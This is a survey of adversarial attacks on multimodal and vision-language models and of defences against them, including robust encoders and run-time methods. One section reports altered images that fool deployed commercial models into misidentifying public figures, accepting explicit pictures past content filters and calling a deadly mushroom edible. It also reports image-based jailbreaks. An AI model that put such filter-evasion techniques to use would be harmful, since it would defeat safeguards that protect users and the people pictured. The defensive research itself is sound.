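In *Can audio-visual integration strengthen robustness under multimodal attacks?*, Tian and Xu (2021) trained a network to recognise which of 11 instruments someone is playing in a video. It correctly classified 88.5% of unaltered clips, compared with 81.7% for a network using only the picture and 59.6% for one using only the sound. Altering only the sound with PGD reduced the combined network's accuracy to 13.5%. A network that ignored the sound would have stayed at 81.7%, so under this attack using both inputs made the network much less accurate than using the picture alone. Altering only the picture reduced the combined network's accuracy to 1.9%, and altering both reduced it to zero.

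They also compared networks under a single-step attack that alters everything each network receives. On the music clips, the combined network did slightly better than the picture-only network (15.4% against 11.5%, a difference of about four clips). On a larger collection of human activities, it did worse (8.1% against 18.7%).

A fusion model can appear robust because it has stopped using one of its inputs. Tian and Xu found this when they applied an existing image defence to the music clips. With altered sound, the defended network's accuracy was 81.7%, close to its clean accuracy of 83.7%, but with an altered picture it was 37.5%. The network had learned to rely almost entirely on the picture. Evaluators therefore need to report accuracy under attack on each input separately, along with clean accuracy, which usually falls when a network discards useful information.

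Tian and Xu's own defence trains the sound and picture vectors to be dissimilar, which is meant to make each more distinctive. It then rebuilds each vector from a few vectors of clean training clips, to remove some of the attacker's changes. Accuracy was 90.4% on clean clips. Under a one-step attack, it was 73.1% with altered sound, 53.9% with an altered picture and 42.3% with both. PGD had lowered the undefended network's accuracy much more than the one-step attack had, so these figures probably overstate the defence's robustness.

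A later comparison supports that suspicion. *Rethinking Audio-Visual Adversarial Vulnerability from Temporal and Modality Perspectives* (Zhang, Liang and colleagues, 2025) introduces an attack designed for video. The attack pushes the sound and picture vectors apart, so that they no longer match, and concentrates on features that stay the same throughout the clip. Alterations built on one model had a success rate of 95.2% across eight models. The attack succeeded about 11 percentage points more often against defences without adversarial training than against those with it. The weaker group included Tian and Xu's method and one from *On Adversarial Robustness of Large-scale Audio Visual Learning* (Li, Qu and colleagues, 2022), which proposed training on blends of examples as an alternative to adversarial training that takes less computation.

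### Protecting the weaker modality

Ordinary multimodal adversarial training attacks every input with the same relative strength, although a model may be much more sensitive to one than to another. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Vulnerability-Aware Robust Multimodal Adversarial Training*, estimate the sensitivity from a single gradient computation. For a small attack,

rise in loss ≈ λ · Σₘ wₘ · ‖gₘ‖ · ‖xₘ‖

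Here xₘ is the vector that represents modality m inside the model, and gₘ is the gradient of the loss with respect to that vector. λ is the overall strength of the attack, and wₘ is the share of that strength the attacker applies to modality m. The shares add up to 1.

Suppose the product of the two lengths is 3 for video and 1 for sound, and λ is 0.1. An attacker who splits the effort equally raises the loss by 0.2, while one who puts it all into the video raises it by 0.3. A defender who treats both modalities alike prepares the model for the weaker attack.

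Their method, VARMAT, adds β · Σₘ ‖gₘ‖ to the training loss, where β sets the strength of the penalty. The modality with the steepest gradient contributes most to the sum, so reducing that gradient can lower the penalty most. They combined VARMAT with four existing one-step adversarial training methods. On CMU-MOSEI, a collection of video clips labelled by sentiment, it raised accuracy under PGD by 3.7 to 12.7 points. The largest gain was from 55.8% to 68.5%, with clean accuracy almost unchanged at 79%. Penalising only the most vulnerable modality gave 62.6%, so penalising the others also helped.

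On AVMNIST, where the model recognises digits from images and speech, VARMAT raised accuracy under PGD attack from 0.4% to 11.1% at best, so the model still misclassified almost nine in ten attacked digits. Accuracy on clean inputs fell from 67.7% to 62.2%.

These attacks altered the vectors inside the model, not the pictures, words or sounds. This makes the modalities easier to compare, but an outside attacker can't change those vectors directly. Attacking the inputs instead can give very different results. A variant of VARMAT that also penalised the length of the vectors reached 75.8% in the main test, but only 7.2% when Zhang and colleagues attacked the model's inputs. VARMAT itself reached 9.6% in that second test with the same training method, and 53.7% with another. The second test was rough, because its changes could exceed the range of valid inputs. VARMAT also trains the model to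 have small gradients, which can hide weaknesses from attacks that follow gradients, the only kind Zhang and colleagues used to test it.

### Changing image and text together

An attacker who can alter both a picture and its text can usually do more damage than one who can alter only one of them, but the two changes have to fit together. *Towards Adversarial Attack on Vision-Language Pre-training Models* (Zhang, Yi and Sang, 2022) gives an example in which a model has to decide whether a picture supports a sentence. Altering the picture alone changed the answer from "entailment" to "contradiction", but adding a separately chosen change to the sentence made the attack fail.

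Separate attacks on a picture and its text can cancel each other out in a model like CLIP, which compares the picture's vector with the text's vector. Suppose both vectors start at the same point on a line, and one attack moves the picture's vector three units to the right. A separate attack on the text may also move its vector three units to the right, so the two still match. An attacker who coordinates the changes can move the vectors in opposite directions, leaving them six units apart.

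Zhang, Yi and Sang's method, Co-Attack, coordinates the changes in this way. In their preliminary tests, the model ALBEF had to find the right caption for an image, and the attacks had a budget of 2/255 for the image and one replaced word for the text. In one typical setting, changing only the text succeeded 7.3% of the time, changing only the image 59.2%, and changing both 66.4%. *VLATTACK* (2023) likewise found that a joint search beat attacks on one modality, in tests of five models on six tasks.

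In *Understanding and Measuring Robustness of Multimodal Learning*, Vishwamitra, Hu and colleagues (2021) attacked the link between the modalities by deleting the parts of the input that matter most to the combined vector. In the worst case, the attack succeeded every time after deleting 1.16% of the input. They found that ordinary adversarial training was not enough to stop it. However, deleting the object a question is about can change the right answer, so some of these successes may not be adversarial examples in the usual sense.

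Odd-one-out fusion helps little against joint attacks on a picture and a text, because there is no third input to compare them with. A certificate can cover both inputs if the defender adds noise to both. *Safety in Embodied AI* (2026) describes MMCert, which applies randomised smoothing across modalities, as the first certified defence for multimodal models.

### Altered images and deployed vision-language models

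The image is usually the easier input to attack in a vision-language model, because an attacker can change pixels gradually but not words. The ALBEF results fit this, although nobody knows how many pixel steps equal one word. The image's advantage is less clear when the attacker has to develop the change on a different model from the target. In *Set-level Guidance Attack* (2023), text changes made on one CLIP model fooled ALBEF in 7.7% of caption searches, compared with 2.0% for image changes. Both rates are low, and later attacks made image changes transfer between models far more reliably.

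In *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (May 2026), Zhang and colleagues used public CLIP encoders to alter pictures, then tested the pictures on models from several companies, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI. The attacks' success rates in the identity and content-filter tests ranged from 22% to 100%.

In the identity test, they altered photographs of ten public figures so that each would pass for each of the other nine. With a budget of 8/255, the results for the 90 images were:

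| Model | Failed to name the real person | Named the attacker's chosen person |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.2 | 95.6% | 54.4% |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 87.8% | 48.9% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 95.6% | 35.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84.4% | 22.2% |

Hiding someone's identity was much easier than replacing it with a chosen one. GPT 5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 are not in the table because they declined to identify people in photographs.

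For the content-filter test, the researchers chose ten explicit pictures that three image-generating models had refused to turn into cartoons. After the researchers altered the pictures, the models accepted 70% to 100% of the requests, depending on the model and the type of alteration. Two commercial detectors of explicit images flagged all the originals but none of the altered versions. In a separate test, a Google model that normally refuses to edit pictures of public figures accepted 86% of the altered ones.

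Training a model to refuse harmful requests can stop some jailbreaks, but it doesn't address attacks that make the image encoder represent a picture as a different, harmless one. The language model then responds appropriately to the wrong picture. For example, Zhang and colleagues altered a photograph of a death cap, a deadly mushroom, so that its encoding resembled that of an edible oyster mushroom. When a user asked Grok about eating it, Grok said it was safe. That would have been a good answer for an oyster mushroom, so the model had no reason under its rules to refuse. Because the error is in the encoding, some researchers try to make the encoder itself more robust.

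Refusing every question of a certain type would prevent some of these errors, but it would make the model less useful and can hide a weakness without removing it. GPT 5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 did answer when the researchers showed them an altered screenshot of a news article about the death of the actor Ahn Sung-ki and asked who the article was about. Both named Elon Musk every time, although the headline contained the actor's name.

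The written words in such a screenshot are a second source of evidence, and they helped under some conditions. When Zhang and colleagues altered only the article's photograph, the attack failed on every model. It also failed in one case when they altered the whole screenshot but asked what the article said about the person. For medicine packages with prominent lettering, they needed a budget of 32/255, four times as large as for ordinary photographs.

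At 4/255, the models almost never named the attacker's chosen person in the identity test. At 8/255, the changes are sometimes visible, especially in high-resolution pictures. The researchers also picked suitable pictures by hand for their individual examples, so the rates don't apply to arbitrary pictures. But they did not look for the strongest possible attack, so a determined attacker could probably do better.

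Checking a model's answer with another tool helps only if that tool doesn't share the model's weakness. Zhang and colleagues altered a photograph of Donald Trump to resemble one of Elon Musk, and Google's reverse image search returned results about Musk. A model that used this search to check its answer would have found support for its mistake.

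## Can vision-language models be trained to resist altered images?

Training can make a vision-language model much harder to fool with altered images, but only if the image encoder becomes robust. In one of the strictest tests so far, a model with a robust encoder kept almost half of its usual caption quality under attack, while the same model with an ordinary encoder kept about 1%. Some methods train only a short text prompt, others train the encoder, and the most thorough also train the language model on altered images.

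### Tuning only the prompt

CLIP can sort pictures into classes it was never specifically trained on, a task called zero-shot classification. The user writes a description for each class, such as "This is a photo of a dog", and CLIP picks the description whose vector is most similar to the picture's. Adversarial prompt tuning replaces the fixed wording of the descriptions with trainable vectors and leaves CLIP's weights unchanged. Designers attack the training pictures and adjust these vectors until the attacked pictures match the right classes again. *Adversarial Defense in Vision-Language Models* (Fu and Zhang, 2026) describes two such methods, APT and AdvPT. APT's designers had noticed that robustness depends heavily on the wording of the prompt.

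The method trains very few parameters, but it doesn't undo the attacker's change to the image's vector. It also can't protect a model like LLaVA, which uses CLIP's image encoder without its text encoder. Protecting LLaVA requires changing how the encoder represents the image or how the rest of the model uses that representation.

### TeCoA: matching attacked pictures to their captions

Designers could train CLIP's image encoder as they would any robust classifier, but according to *Navigating the Trade-off* (2025), this breaks the link between pictures and text on which zero-shot classification depends. TeCoA, short for text-guided contrastive adversarial training, keeps the text encoder fixed and trains the image encoder so that attacked pictures still match their descriptions:

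loss = −log [ exp(cos(φ(x′), ψ(t_y)) / τ) / Σₖ exp(cos(φ(x′), ψ(tₖ)) / τ) ]

Here x′ is the attacked image, φ is the image encoder and ψ is the text encoder. t_y is the correct description, and the sum runs over the descriptions of all the classes. cos measures how closely two vectors point in the same direction, and τ is a constant from CLIP's original training. PGD searches for x′, as in adversarial training for image classifiers.

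The original version used only two attack steps and a budget of 1/255. *Quality Text, Robust Vision* (2025) reports that ten steps, a different optimiser and two passes through ImageNet work better.

Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues (2024) point out in *Robust CLIP* that TeCoA's loss uses only the descriptions of ImageNet's classes, so training can distort how the encoder handles everything else. With a training budget of 4/255, clean accuracy on a collection of car models fell from 77.9% to 37.9%. Average clean accuracy over 13 collections other than ImageNet fell from 73.1% to 54.2%, although accuracy under attack at 4/255 rose from zero to 31.9%.

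The other weakness is that the cosine ignores a vector's length. The vectors (3, 4) and (30, 40) have the same cosine with any text, so TeCoA's loss treats them alike. But LLaVA's projection layer uses the length too, so a vector ten times as long can give the language model a very different input.

### FARE: keeping the original vectors

Schlarmann and colleagues' own method, FARE, uses no text at all. It trains the encoder to give an attacked picture the same vector that the original encoder gave the clean one:

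loss = maximum over x′ of ‖φ(x′) − φ₀(x)‖², subject to ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε

φ₀ is the original encoder, which stays fixed, and x is the clean picture. The change is limited in the L-infinity norm. The training needs no labels, and its two passes through ImageNet take about 0.2% as much computation as CLIP's original training.

This loss also lets designers put the new encoder into an existing vision-language model without retraining anything else. The permitted versions of x′ include the clean picture, unchanged, so the maximum can be small only if that picture's vector stays near its old position. The projection layer and the language model then receive almost the same vectors as before.

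Schlarmann and colleagues also proved that a small change in an image's vector has a limited effect on how closely CLIP matches the image to any text. If the original vector has length 10 and the new one is a distance of 1 away, the image's cosine similarity with any text changes by at most 2 × 1/10 = 0.2.

They tested the encoders in LLaVA-1.5-7B, which has about 7 billion parameters. The table shows results for encoders trained and attacked at a budget of 4/255. The caption scores use CIDEr, which counts the words and short phrases that a caption shares with several human-written captions of the same picture, and gives more weight to those that are rare elsewhere. Good captions can score above 100. VQAv2 is a collection of questions about pictures.

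| Encoder in LLaVA | COCO captions, clean | COCO captions, attacked | VQAv2 accuracy, clean | VQAv2 accuracy, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary CLIP | 115.5 | 3.1 | 74.5% | 0.0% |
| TeCoA | 88.3 | 35.3 | 63.2% | 31.7% |
| FARE | 102.4 | 40.9 | 68.3% | 30.5% |

FARE's main advantage is on clean pictures, where it loses about half as much performance as TeCoA. Both encoders did better against an attacker trying to make LLaVA output an exact text, such as advice to sell stocks or a link to a website. This attack succeeded in all 150 attempts at 4/255 with ordinary CLIP, but never with either robust encoder. The attack took 10,000 steps, and Schlarmann and colleagues found that it was much less successful with only 500, so a shorter test would have overstated the robustness of weaker encoders.

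Images altered to fool a model with the ordinary CLIP encoder also had almost no effect on models with a robust encoder. This result applies to attackers who use the standard public encoder, but FARE's weights are public too, and an attacker could use those to alter images instead.

A robust encoder only partly protects against jailbreaks. Given 40 harmful prompts and an unaltered picture, LLaVA complied with 12 prompts using the ordinary CLIP encoder and 13 using FARE. When the attacker could alter the picture by up to 16/255, those numbers rose to 24 and 15. FARE thus prevented most of the extra compliance caused by the altered picture, but it couldn't change how the language model responds to harmful prompts in general. When the limit was raised to 64/255, LLaVA with FARE complied with 23. Schlarmann and colleagues call this test preliminary and warn that it may overestimate robustness.

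### Variations on the same idea

Sim-CLIP, like FARE, trains the encoder without labels and keeps its vectors close to CLIP's. AdPO instead uses preference optimisation, a method common in training chatbots. It trains the encoder so that the model prefers correct outputs for clean pictures and rejects the outputs an attack produces. *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (Malik, Naseer and Khan, 2026) found that AdPO did better than FARE on both clean and attacked pictures, but had much the same limits under the strongest attack tested.

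A more recent variation, TRAG, changes which movements of the vector count most. Cui, Guan and Zhang (2026), in *Textual Response-Aware Guidance for Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness of Vision-Language Models*, note that FARE penalises movement equally in every direction, although some directions matter more for matching pictures with text. They calculate how the text encoder's output moves when the embeddings of a class name change slightly, and use the results to build a matrix M for each picture. The penalty is then

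Δrᵀ · M · Δr

where Δr is the difference between the attacked picture's vector and the original clean one, both scaled to length 1. If M were the identity matrix, every direction would count equally, much as in FARE. TRAG gives more weight to the directions in which text vectors tend to move.

With a small CLIP encoder and an attack budget of 2/255, average accuracy over 16 image datasets was 59.6% on unaltered images and 35.1% under attack, compared with 57.1% and 29.3% for FARE. Training took about four hours on two consumer graphics cards. In LLaVA, however, scores under attack were only slightly higher than FARE's, at 73.5 versus 70.1 for COCO captions and 51.1% versus 50.7% for VQAv2.

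Even these scores under attack are probably too high. Schlarmann and colleagues measured 53.6 for FARE on COCO captions at the same budget, well below the 70.1 that Cui and colleagues report. Cui and colleagues' supposedly stronger attack also left every model with more correct answers on VQAv2 than the weaker one did. The ranking of the methods may still be right, but the scores can't be compared across papers.

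### Attacking the pictures from the start

TeCoA and FARE both adapt an already trained encoder, because training CLIP takes a lot of compute and adversarial training multiplies that amount. In *Double Visual Defense*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2025) suspected that this short adaptation overfits to ImageNet. They trained an encoder called ΔCLIP from scratch on images and captions from the web. In every batch, an attack alters the images so that they match the wrong captions, and the encoder learns to match them with the right ones.

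To limit the computation, they began with small pictures and few attack steps:

1. 5.12 billion samples at 112 by 112 pixels, with two attack steps.
2. 512 million samples at 224 by 224 pixels, with three attack steps.
3. 128 million samples at 336 by 336 pixels, with four attack steps and a budget of 8/255 instead of 4/255.

Training ΔCLIP took about a week on a large cluster of Google's TPU chips. It used more than 2,000 times as many samples as FARE, which was trained on two passes through ImageNet. At an attack strength of 4/255, ΔCLIP correctly classified 60.0% of attacked ImageNet pictures, compared with 35.4% for FARE. On the collection of car models, which ImageNet hardly covers, ΔCLIP scored 88.0% and FARE scored 12.7%.

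Satellite pictures were an exception. ΔCLIP correctly classified only 37.8% of the clean ones, compared with about 62% for ordinary CLIP. Under attack, ΔCLIP's accuracy fell to 5.0%. ΔCLIP is also a larger network than the CLIP encoder that FARE adapts, and it takes larger pictures as input, so the attacks during training don't explain all of its advantage.

### Training the whole model on attacked pictures

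Wang and colleagues then trained LLaVA with ΔCLIP as its encoder, and in some versions attacked the pictures during this training too. LLaVA normally learns to answer by predicting each word of a good answer from the picture, the question and the words so far. In the adversarial version, the attack looks for a change δ to the picture that makes the correct words least likely:

maximum over δ of −Σₜ log p(yₜ | x + δ, question, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

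Training then adjusts the model to predict the correct words anyway. Wang and colleagues also train the image encoder, but at a twentieth of the learning rate used for the rest of the model. The attacked columns show results for an attack budget of 8/255.

| Encoder and training | COCO captions, clean | COCO captions, attacked | VQAv2 accuracy, clean | VQAv2 accuracy, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
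| Ordinary CLIP | 121.7 | 2.6 | 71.5% | 0.0% |
| FARE | 106.8 | 30.4 | 66.4% | 20.7% |
| ΔCLIP | 120.1 | 76.4 | 74.8% | 41.1% |
| ΔCLIP, then adversarial training at 4/255 | 116.6 | 79.8 | 73.8% | 43.9% |
| ΔCLIP, then adversarial training at 8/255 | 108.6 | 81.3 | 69.5% | 52.4% |

Most of the gain came from the encoder. Adversarial training of the whole model with a perturbation limit of 8/255 added 11 points on questions about altered images, but lowered the caption score on unaltered images by almost 12.

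They also attacked the models with a budget of 16/255, trying to make them output an exact text. The attack succeeded in 65.0% of attempts with FARE, 26.7% with TeCoA and 3.3% with the model in the last row. TeCoA's result makes it look better than it is, because this test counts any other output as a successful defence, including a caption unrelated to the picture. In the same test at 4/255, where every robust encoder blocked the attack, the captions scored an average of 65.2 with TeCoA, 80.4 with FARE and 107.8 with the model in the last row.

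At 16/255, pictures altered to fool the adversarially trained models contained partly readable versions of the target text, so the attack had begun to change what people saw, as it had with the invalid CIFAR-10 pictures.

### A stricter comparison

In June 2026, Malik and colleagues compared encoders on more equal terms. They again used LLaVA-1.5-7B, but gave the main encoders pictures of the same resolution, retraining FARE and Sim-CLIP to match. Their preferred encoder, AdvXLCLIP-L, is the same size as ordinary CLIP and was trained with a CLIP-style adversarial method on pictures and text from the web.

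They tested on 500 random images from each of six datasets, two for captioning and four for question answering, with a perturbation budget of 8/255. Their strongest attack first tries to push the model away from several correct captions or answers in turn. It then drops the images on which the model has failed and attacks the rest again with more precise arithmetic.

| Encoder and training | Average caption score, clean | Average caption score, attacked | Question accuracy, clean | Question accuracy, attacked |
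|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary CLIP | 100.34 | 1.09 | 54.55% | 0% |
| Ordinary CLIP, then adversarial training of LLaVA | 54.83 | about 0 | 36.55% | about 0% |
| Sim-CLIP | 85.63 | 11.18 | 46.37% | 13.12% |
| FARE | 87.56 | 13.03 | 48.54% | 14.19% |
| ViT-B/16, adversarially trained on ImageNet only | 54.33 | 7.26 | 36.60% | 10.12% |
| AdvXL-G, adversarially pretrained on web data, then trained on ImageNet | 85.71 | 34.39 | 45.81% | 22.40% |
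| AdvXLCLIP-L, adversarially pretrained on web data only | 96.10 | 41.57 | 51.86% | 25.92% |
| AdvXLCLIP-L, then adversarial training of LLaVA | 92.11 | 43.47 | 49.44% | 30.19% |

Scores depended heavily on the strength of the attack. Under a simpler attack that used a single correct caption or answer, with the same budget, FARE's average caption score was 38.98 instead of 13.03, and even ordinary CLIP answered 12.48% of the questions correctly.

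Under attack, the web-pretrained encoder scored about 28 points higher than FARE on captions and 12 points higher on questions, and it also did better on clean pictures. Adversarial training of LLaVA then added 1.9 points on captions and 4.3 on questions. These extra gains are small given 500 pictures per collection, but scores rose on all six collections. A larger version of the web-pretrained encoder did about as well on captions without this extra training, averaging about 44 under attack and 100 on clean pictures.

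Robust encoders also affect how often a model reports objects that aren't in the picture. On POPE, which measures this (higher is better), LLaVA scored 86.4 with ordinary CLIP, 77.1 with FARE and 84.8 with the fully trained model. Malik and colleagues' robust models produced much less toxic text under jailbreak attacks that used altered pictures.

### Is closeness to CLIP what holds FARE back?

Malik and colleagues argue that FARE, Sim-CLIP and AdPO are limited in how robust they can become because they keep their vectors close to CLIP's. An encoder without this requirement can produce vectors that differ more from CLIP's, and LLaVA's other parts can then be trained to work with it.

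The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of requiring an encoder to stay close to CLIP, because the web-pretrained encoder also learned from vastly more pictures. The ViT-B/16 encoder in the table didn't have to stay close to CLIP, but it was trained only on ImageNet and did worse than FARE. The amount and variety of data may therefore matter more than the requirement. ΔCLIP's results fit either explanation, since it too had more data and more freedom. To separate the two, researchers would have to train FARE on web-scale data, or free an ImageNet-trained CLIP encoder from the requirement and retrain LLaVA around it.

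A second conclusion is that the encoder has to learn from pictures and text together, because robustness learned from pictures alone "does not transfer to multimodal reasoning". The main evidence is again the ViT-B/16 encoder, which is smaller than the others and was trained only on ImageNet. No encoder in the comparison was adversarially trained on a web-scale collection of pictures without text, so the experiment can't show how much the text contributed. One suggestive result is that AdvXL-G, which was trained further on ImageNet, did worse than AdvXLCLIP-L despite being larger, so the extra training seems to have done harm.

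Malik and colleagues offer a way to choose an encoder with little compute before training a whole vision-language model. They fit a linear layer that converts the encoder's vectors into CLIP's, then test how well the converted vectors match text under a weak attack. The encoders pretrained on web data did much better in this test than those trained only on ImageNet, as they later did in LLaVA.

### Why adversarial training failed with ordinary CLIP

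Adversarial training of LLaVA with an ordinary CLIP encoder left robustness at zero and cut the average caption score on unaltered images from 100.3 to 54.8. Malik and colleagues conclude that such training strictly requires a robust encoder, because training on fragile image vectors disrupts the connection between vision and language.

In this experiment, however, the encoder stayed frozen, and only the projection layer and the language model were trained. An attacker could therefore distort the picture's vectors as easily after training as before. If an attack makes the encoder represent a photograph of horses as something else, the language model has little information from which to produce the right caption. The language model probably learned to rely less on the picture, which would explain the poor captions for clean pictures. The result shows that the later parts of the model can't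 make up for a fragile encoder, but the experiment didn't test what would happen if the encoder were trained too.

Wang and colleagues did let the encoder change, and adversarial training with ordinary CLIP still produced what they called a "completely crashed model". This lends some support to Malik and colleagues' conclusion, but Wang and colleagues report no scores for the failed model, and the encoder's learning rate was very low. TeCoA and FARE show that adversarial training can make ordinary CLIP fairly robust when it is applied directly to the encoder. It therefore seems safest to train the encoder first and the whole model afterwards. Neither Wang's team nor Malik's reports testing FARE followed by adversarial training of the whole model, which would take far less computation than pretraining on billions of pictures.

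Other evidence points to the encoder as the weak part. The average cosine similarity between the features that reach the language model from clean and attacked versions of the same picture was 0.53 with ordinary CLIP and about 0.95 with the fully trained robust model. *Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models* (2026) describes an attack that computes gradients only through the image encoder, and finds that current vision-language models are still vulnerable to it.

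The two teams disagree about whether to keep updating a robust encoder during adversarial training of the whole model. When Malik and colleagues updated it, the average caption score under their strongest attack fell from 43.5 to 35.1, so they recommend keeping it frozen. When Wang and colleagues updated ΔCLIP, robustness rose, even when they matched Malik and colleagues' training budget and number of attack steps. Wang and colleagues' low learning rate may have protected the encoder, but the two studies also used different encoders, and neither tested several learning rates.

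### Training only the text decoder

An earlier study seems to contradict all this. In *AI Safety in Practice*, Rashid and Rivas (2024) trained a small captioning model that combines an image encoder with GPT-2. They used BLEU, which scores captions from 0 to 1 by the word sequences they share with human captions. On COCO, the model scored 0.281 after ordinary training and 0.143 when given adversarial examples. Adversarial training of the whole model gave 0.289, training only the text decoder gave 0.250, and training only the image encoder gave 0.092. They concluded that designers could save computation by training only the decoder.

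This study used the one-step fast gradient sign method, a far weaker attack than the later ones, and its large budget of 0.1 can't make up for a poor search. Rashid and Rivas don't describe running new attacks against the finished models, so the decoder may have learned to handle only one predictable kind of distortion. The scores are also hard to interpret as robustness, because the adversarially trained model did slightly better than the ordinary model did without an attack.

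The low score for training only the encoder probably reflects a failure of the training, since it is worse than the 0.143 with adversarial examples. The encoder's vectors changed while the decoder that interprets them stayed fixed. FARE avoids this problem by keeping the vectors near their original positions. Malik and colleagues' experiment with a frozen encoder better shows how a model would hold up against a determined attacker, and in that experiment the language model and projection layer gained no robustness.

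### Larger models, other inputs and joint attacks

Nearly all the evidence about complete vision-language models comes from LLaVA-1.5-7B, a small model from 2023. Schlarmann and colleagues found that their robust encoders also helped in OpenFlamingo, which uses a different language model and connects it to the encoder differently. Malik and colleagues found that their web-pretrained encoder beat FARE in OpenFlamingo, but their score averages clean and attacked results. Schlarmann and colleagues also tested a 13-billion-parameter LLaVA model, but only on clean images. None of these studies adversarially trained a model close in size to the leading models of 2026.

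Some evidence comes from a newer encoder, SigLIP, which many recent models use in place of CLIP. Cui and colleagues applied TRAG to SigLIP and tested how often it ranked a correct caption first for COCO pictures. TRAG raised this rate from 0.5% to 37.9% under attack at 2/255, but lowered it from 63.9% to 59.7% on clean pictures. The researchers did not put this encoder into a vision-language model.

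All of these methods train against altered pictures, and none of the studies tests sound or video. Wang and colleagues leave text-based attacks and other model designs to future work. Fu and Zhang list joint attacks on picture and text as an open problem, though one method in their overview, MMCoA, trains both of CLIP's encoders to resist such attacks.

Cui and colleagues tested CLIP with joint attacks in a search task, matching pictures with captions. TRAG did better than seven other training methods, but the comparison has no figures for ordinary CLIP, so it doesn't show how much any of the methods helped. For every encoder, changing the picture and text separately did more damage than the coordinated Co-Attack, which had been stronger in earlier tests. An attack designed for robust encoders might therefore do considerably more damage. No comparable results exist for a complete vision-language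 model that was adversarially trained and then attacked through its picture and question together.

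## Can a vision-language model be protected at run time without retraining?

A run-time defence changes the picture, the prompt or the model's internal vectors each time somebody uses the model, without changing its weights. Such defences work well against attackers who didn't anticipate them, but the simple ones mostly fail against attackers who did. Diffusion purification has held up better so far, but few researchers have attacked it in this setting.

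Run-time defences are useful because training a robust encoder like ΔCLIP takes a great deal of computation, and a company that deploys somebody else's model may not be able to retrain it. Fu and Zhang point out that these defences also need no labelled data. They tend to do little harm to accuracy on clean pictures. In Fu and Zhang's comparison on photographs of pets, CLIP with the FARE encoder correctly classified 79.4% of clean pictures and 31.1% of attacked ones. COLA, a run-time method that maps the picture's vector into the space of the class descriptions, correctly classified 87.9% of clean pictures and 77.2% of attacked ones.

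That comparison used a budget of only 1/255, and it probably also favours COLA because of how the attacks are made. *Beyond False Stability* (2026) describes the usual test, in which researchers make the adversarial images against plain CLIP and only then switch on the defence. The attacker so knows nothing about a run-time defence, whereas an attack on a robust encoder normally uses that encoder's own weights.

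### Noise on the picture

Malik and colleagues tested perhaps the simplest defence, adding random noise to every picture before the model processes it. Their strongest attack at 8/255 had left LLaVA with the ordinary CLIP encoder almost useless. Adding noise raised its caption scores and question-answering accuracy under this attack to roughly the level of models with robust encoders, and hardly lowered its scores on clean pictures.

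They explain this by where the attack puts the picture's vector. Moderate noise moves a clean picture's vector only slightly, so the model's answer stays the same. An attacked picture's vector is much less stable, so noise moves it further and brings it closer to the clean picture's. The average similarity between the image features of attacked and clean pictures rose from 0.53 to 0.71 with noise. In their fully trained robust model, where the two were already very similar, noise added little.

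The gain also held when the attacker used EOT to average over a range of noise that covered the defender's. But Malik and colleagues call noise a practical black-box defence and don't claim that it would stop a fully informed white-box attacker. Their caution seems right, because averaging over noise is the first step in an adaptive attack on a random defence, and a similarity of 0.71 is still well below the robust model's 0.95.

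Test-time counterattack (TTC) adds a calculated change to the incoming picture instead of random noise. It uses PGD to push the picture's vector as far as possible from its starting point, in the hope of moving it out of the region where the attacker put it. The objective doesn't steer the vector towards the right answer. *ReACT-CLIP* (2026) reports that existing methods of this kind get much worse as attacks get stronger, and adjusts the correction for each picture by comparing how far its vector drifts under weak and strong noise. *FPT-Noise* (2025) also adapts its noise to the picture and raised CLIP's robust accuracy by 52 points, but this was again measured at 1/255 and against attackers unaware of the defence.

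### When the attack gives away the answer

A defence called ATAC shows how misleading such tests can be. Su and Balogh (2025), in *ATAC*, make five altered copies of each picture, one mirrored and four slightly rotated, and measure how CLIP's vector shifts between the original and each copy. If dᵢ is the shift for copy i and d̄ is the average shift, they compute

τ = (1/n) · Σᵢ cos(dᵢ, d̄)

The shifts point in different directions when the picture is clean, and τ is low. They tend to point the same way when the picture has been attacked, because each alteration undoes part of the same attack. If τ is above 0.85, ATAC uses the average shift to correct the picture's vector.

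On 13 image collections, under a ten-step PGD attack at 4/255, ATAC had an average robust accuracy of 80.9%. Its clean accuracy was only 60.2%, so the attack seemed to make the model better at recognising pictures. Su and Balogh traced this to the attack itself. PGD normally pushes a picture away from its correct label, so the direction of the push reveals what that label was, and ATAC can reverse it. They tested the explanation with attacks that reveal less, on six of the collections:

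| Attack | ATAC's accuracy |
|---|---|
| PGD away from the correct label | 81.4% |
| The same, stopping at the first error | 54.1% |
| PGD away from the original vector, without using labels | 37.5% |
| PGD towards a chosen wrong label | 35.4% |

None of these attackers knew about ATAC. Su and Balogh then designed an attack with knowledge of the defence, which deliberately triggers the correction and raises the loss of the corrected result. On a partly different set of six collections, this lowered ATAC's accuracy from 76.7% to 7.2%. A similar attack lowered TTC's from 16.5% to 1.3%. A model that gets more than nine in ten attacked pictures wrong is of little use to a defender, though Su and Balogh describe the remaining robustness as nontrivial.

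### Changing the prompt

Other methods leave the picture alone and adjust the text. Sheng, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *R-TPT*, tune CLIP's class descriptions separately for each incoming picture. Since nobody has labelled that picture, they can't train towards the right answer. They train towards confident answers instead, by lowering the entropy of the predicted probabilities p:

H(p) = −Σₖ pₖ · log pₖ

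With two classes, probabilities of 0.5 and 0.5 give an entropy of 0.69, while a more confident prediction of 0.9 and 0.1 gives 0.33. R-TPT applies this measure to altered copies of the picture, then combines their predictions, giving more weight to the copies it rates as more reliable. Its weakness is that a model can be confident in a wrong answer, and an attack can cause this.

In Su and Balogh's comparison, R-TPT had an average robust accuracy of 33.1%. It used 64 copies of each picture and took 916 seconds to process 1,000 pictures, compared with 3.6 seconds for plain CLIP and 18.4 seconds for ATAC. A later variant in *Towards Fine-Grained Robustness* (2026) concentrates on the informative parts of the picture. It reached 45.7% robust accuracy on a different set of tasks and raised clean accuracy from 61.4% to 63.0%.

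The operator of a model that takes written instructions can add a warning to the prompt. Malik and colleagues told LLaVA that the picture could be altered, or that it definitely was, and also tried adding a random string or an unrelated sentence before the request. An earlier study had found that such changes helped, but it had used a weaker attack. Under the strongest attack, all four gave only marginal gains. A warning doesn't change the distorted image vectors. The same prompt changes did add some protection when the model had a robust encoder.

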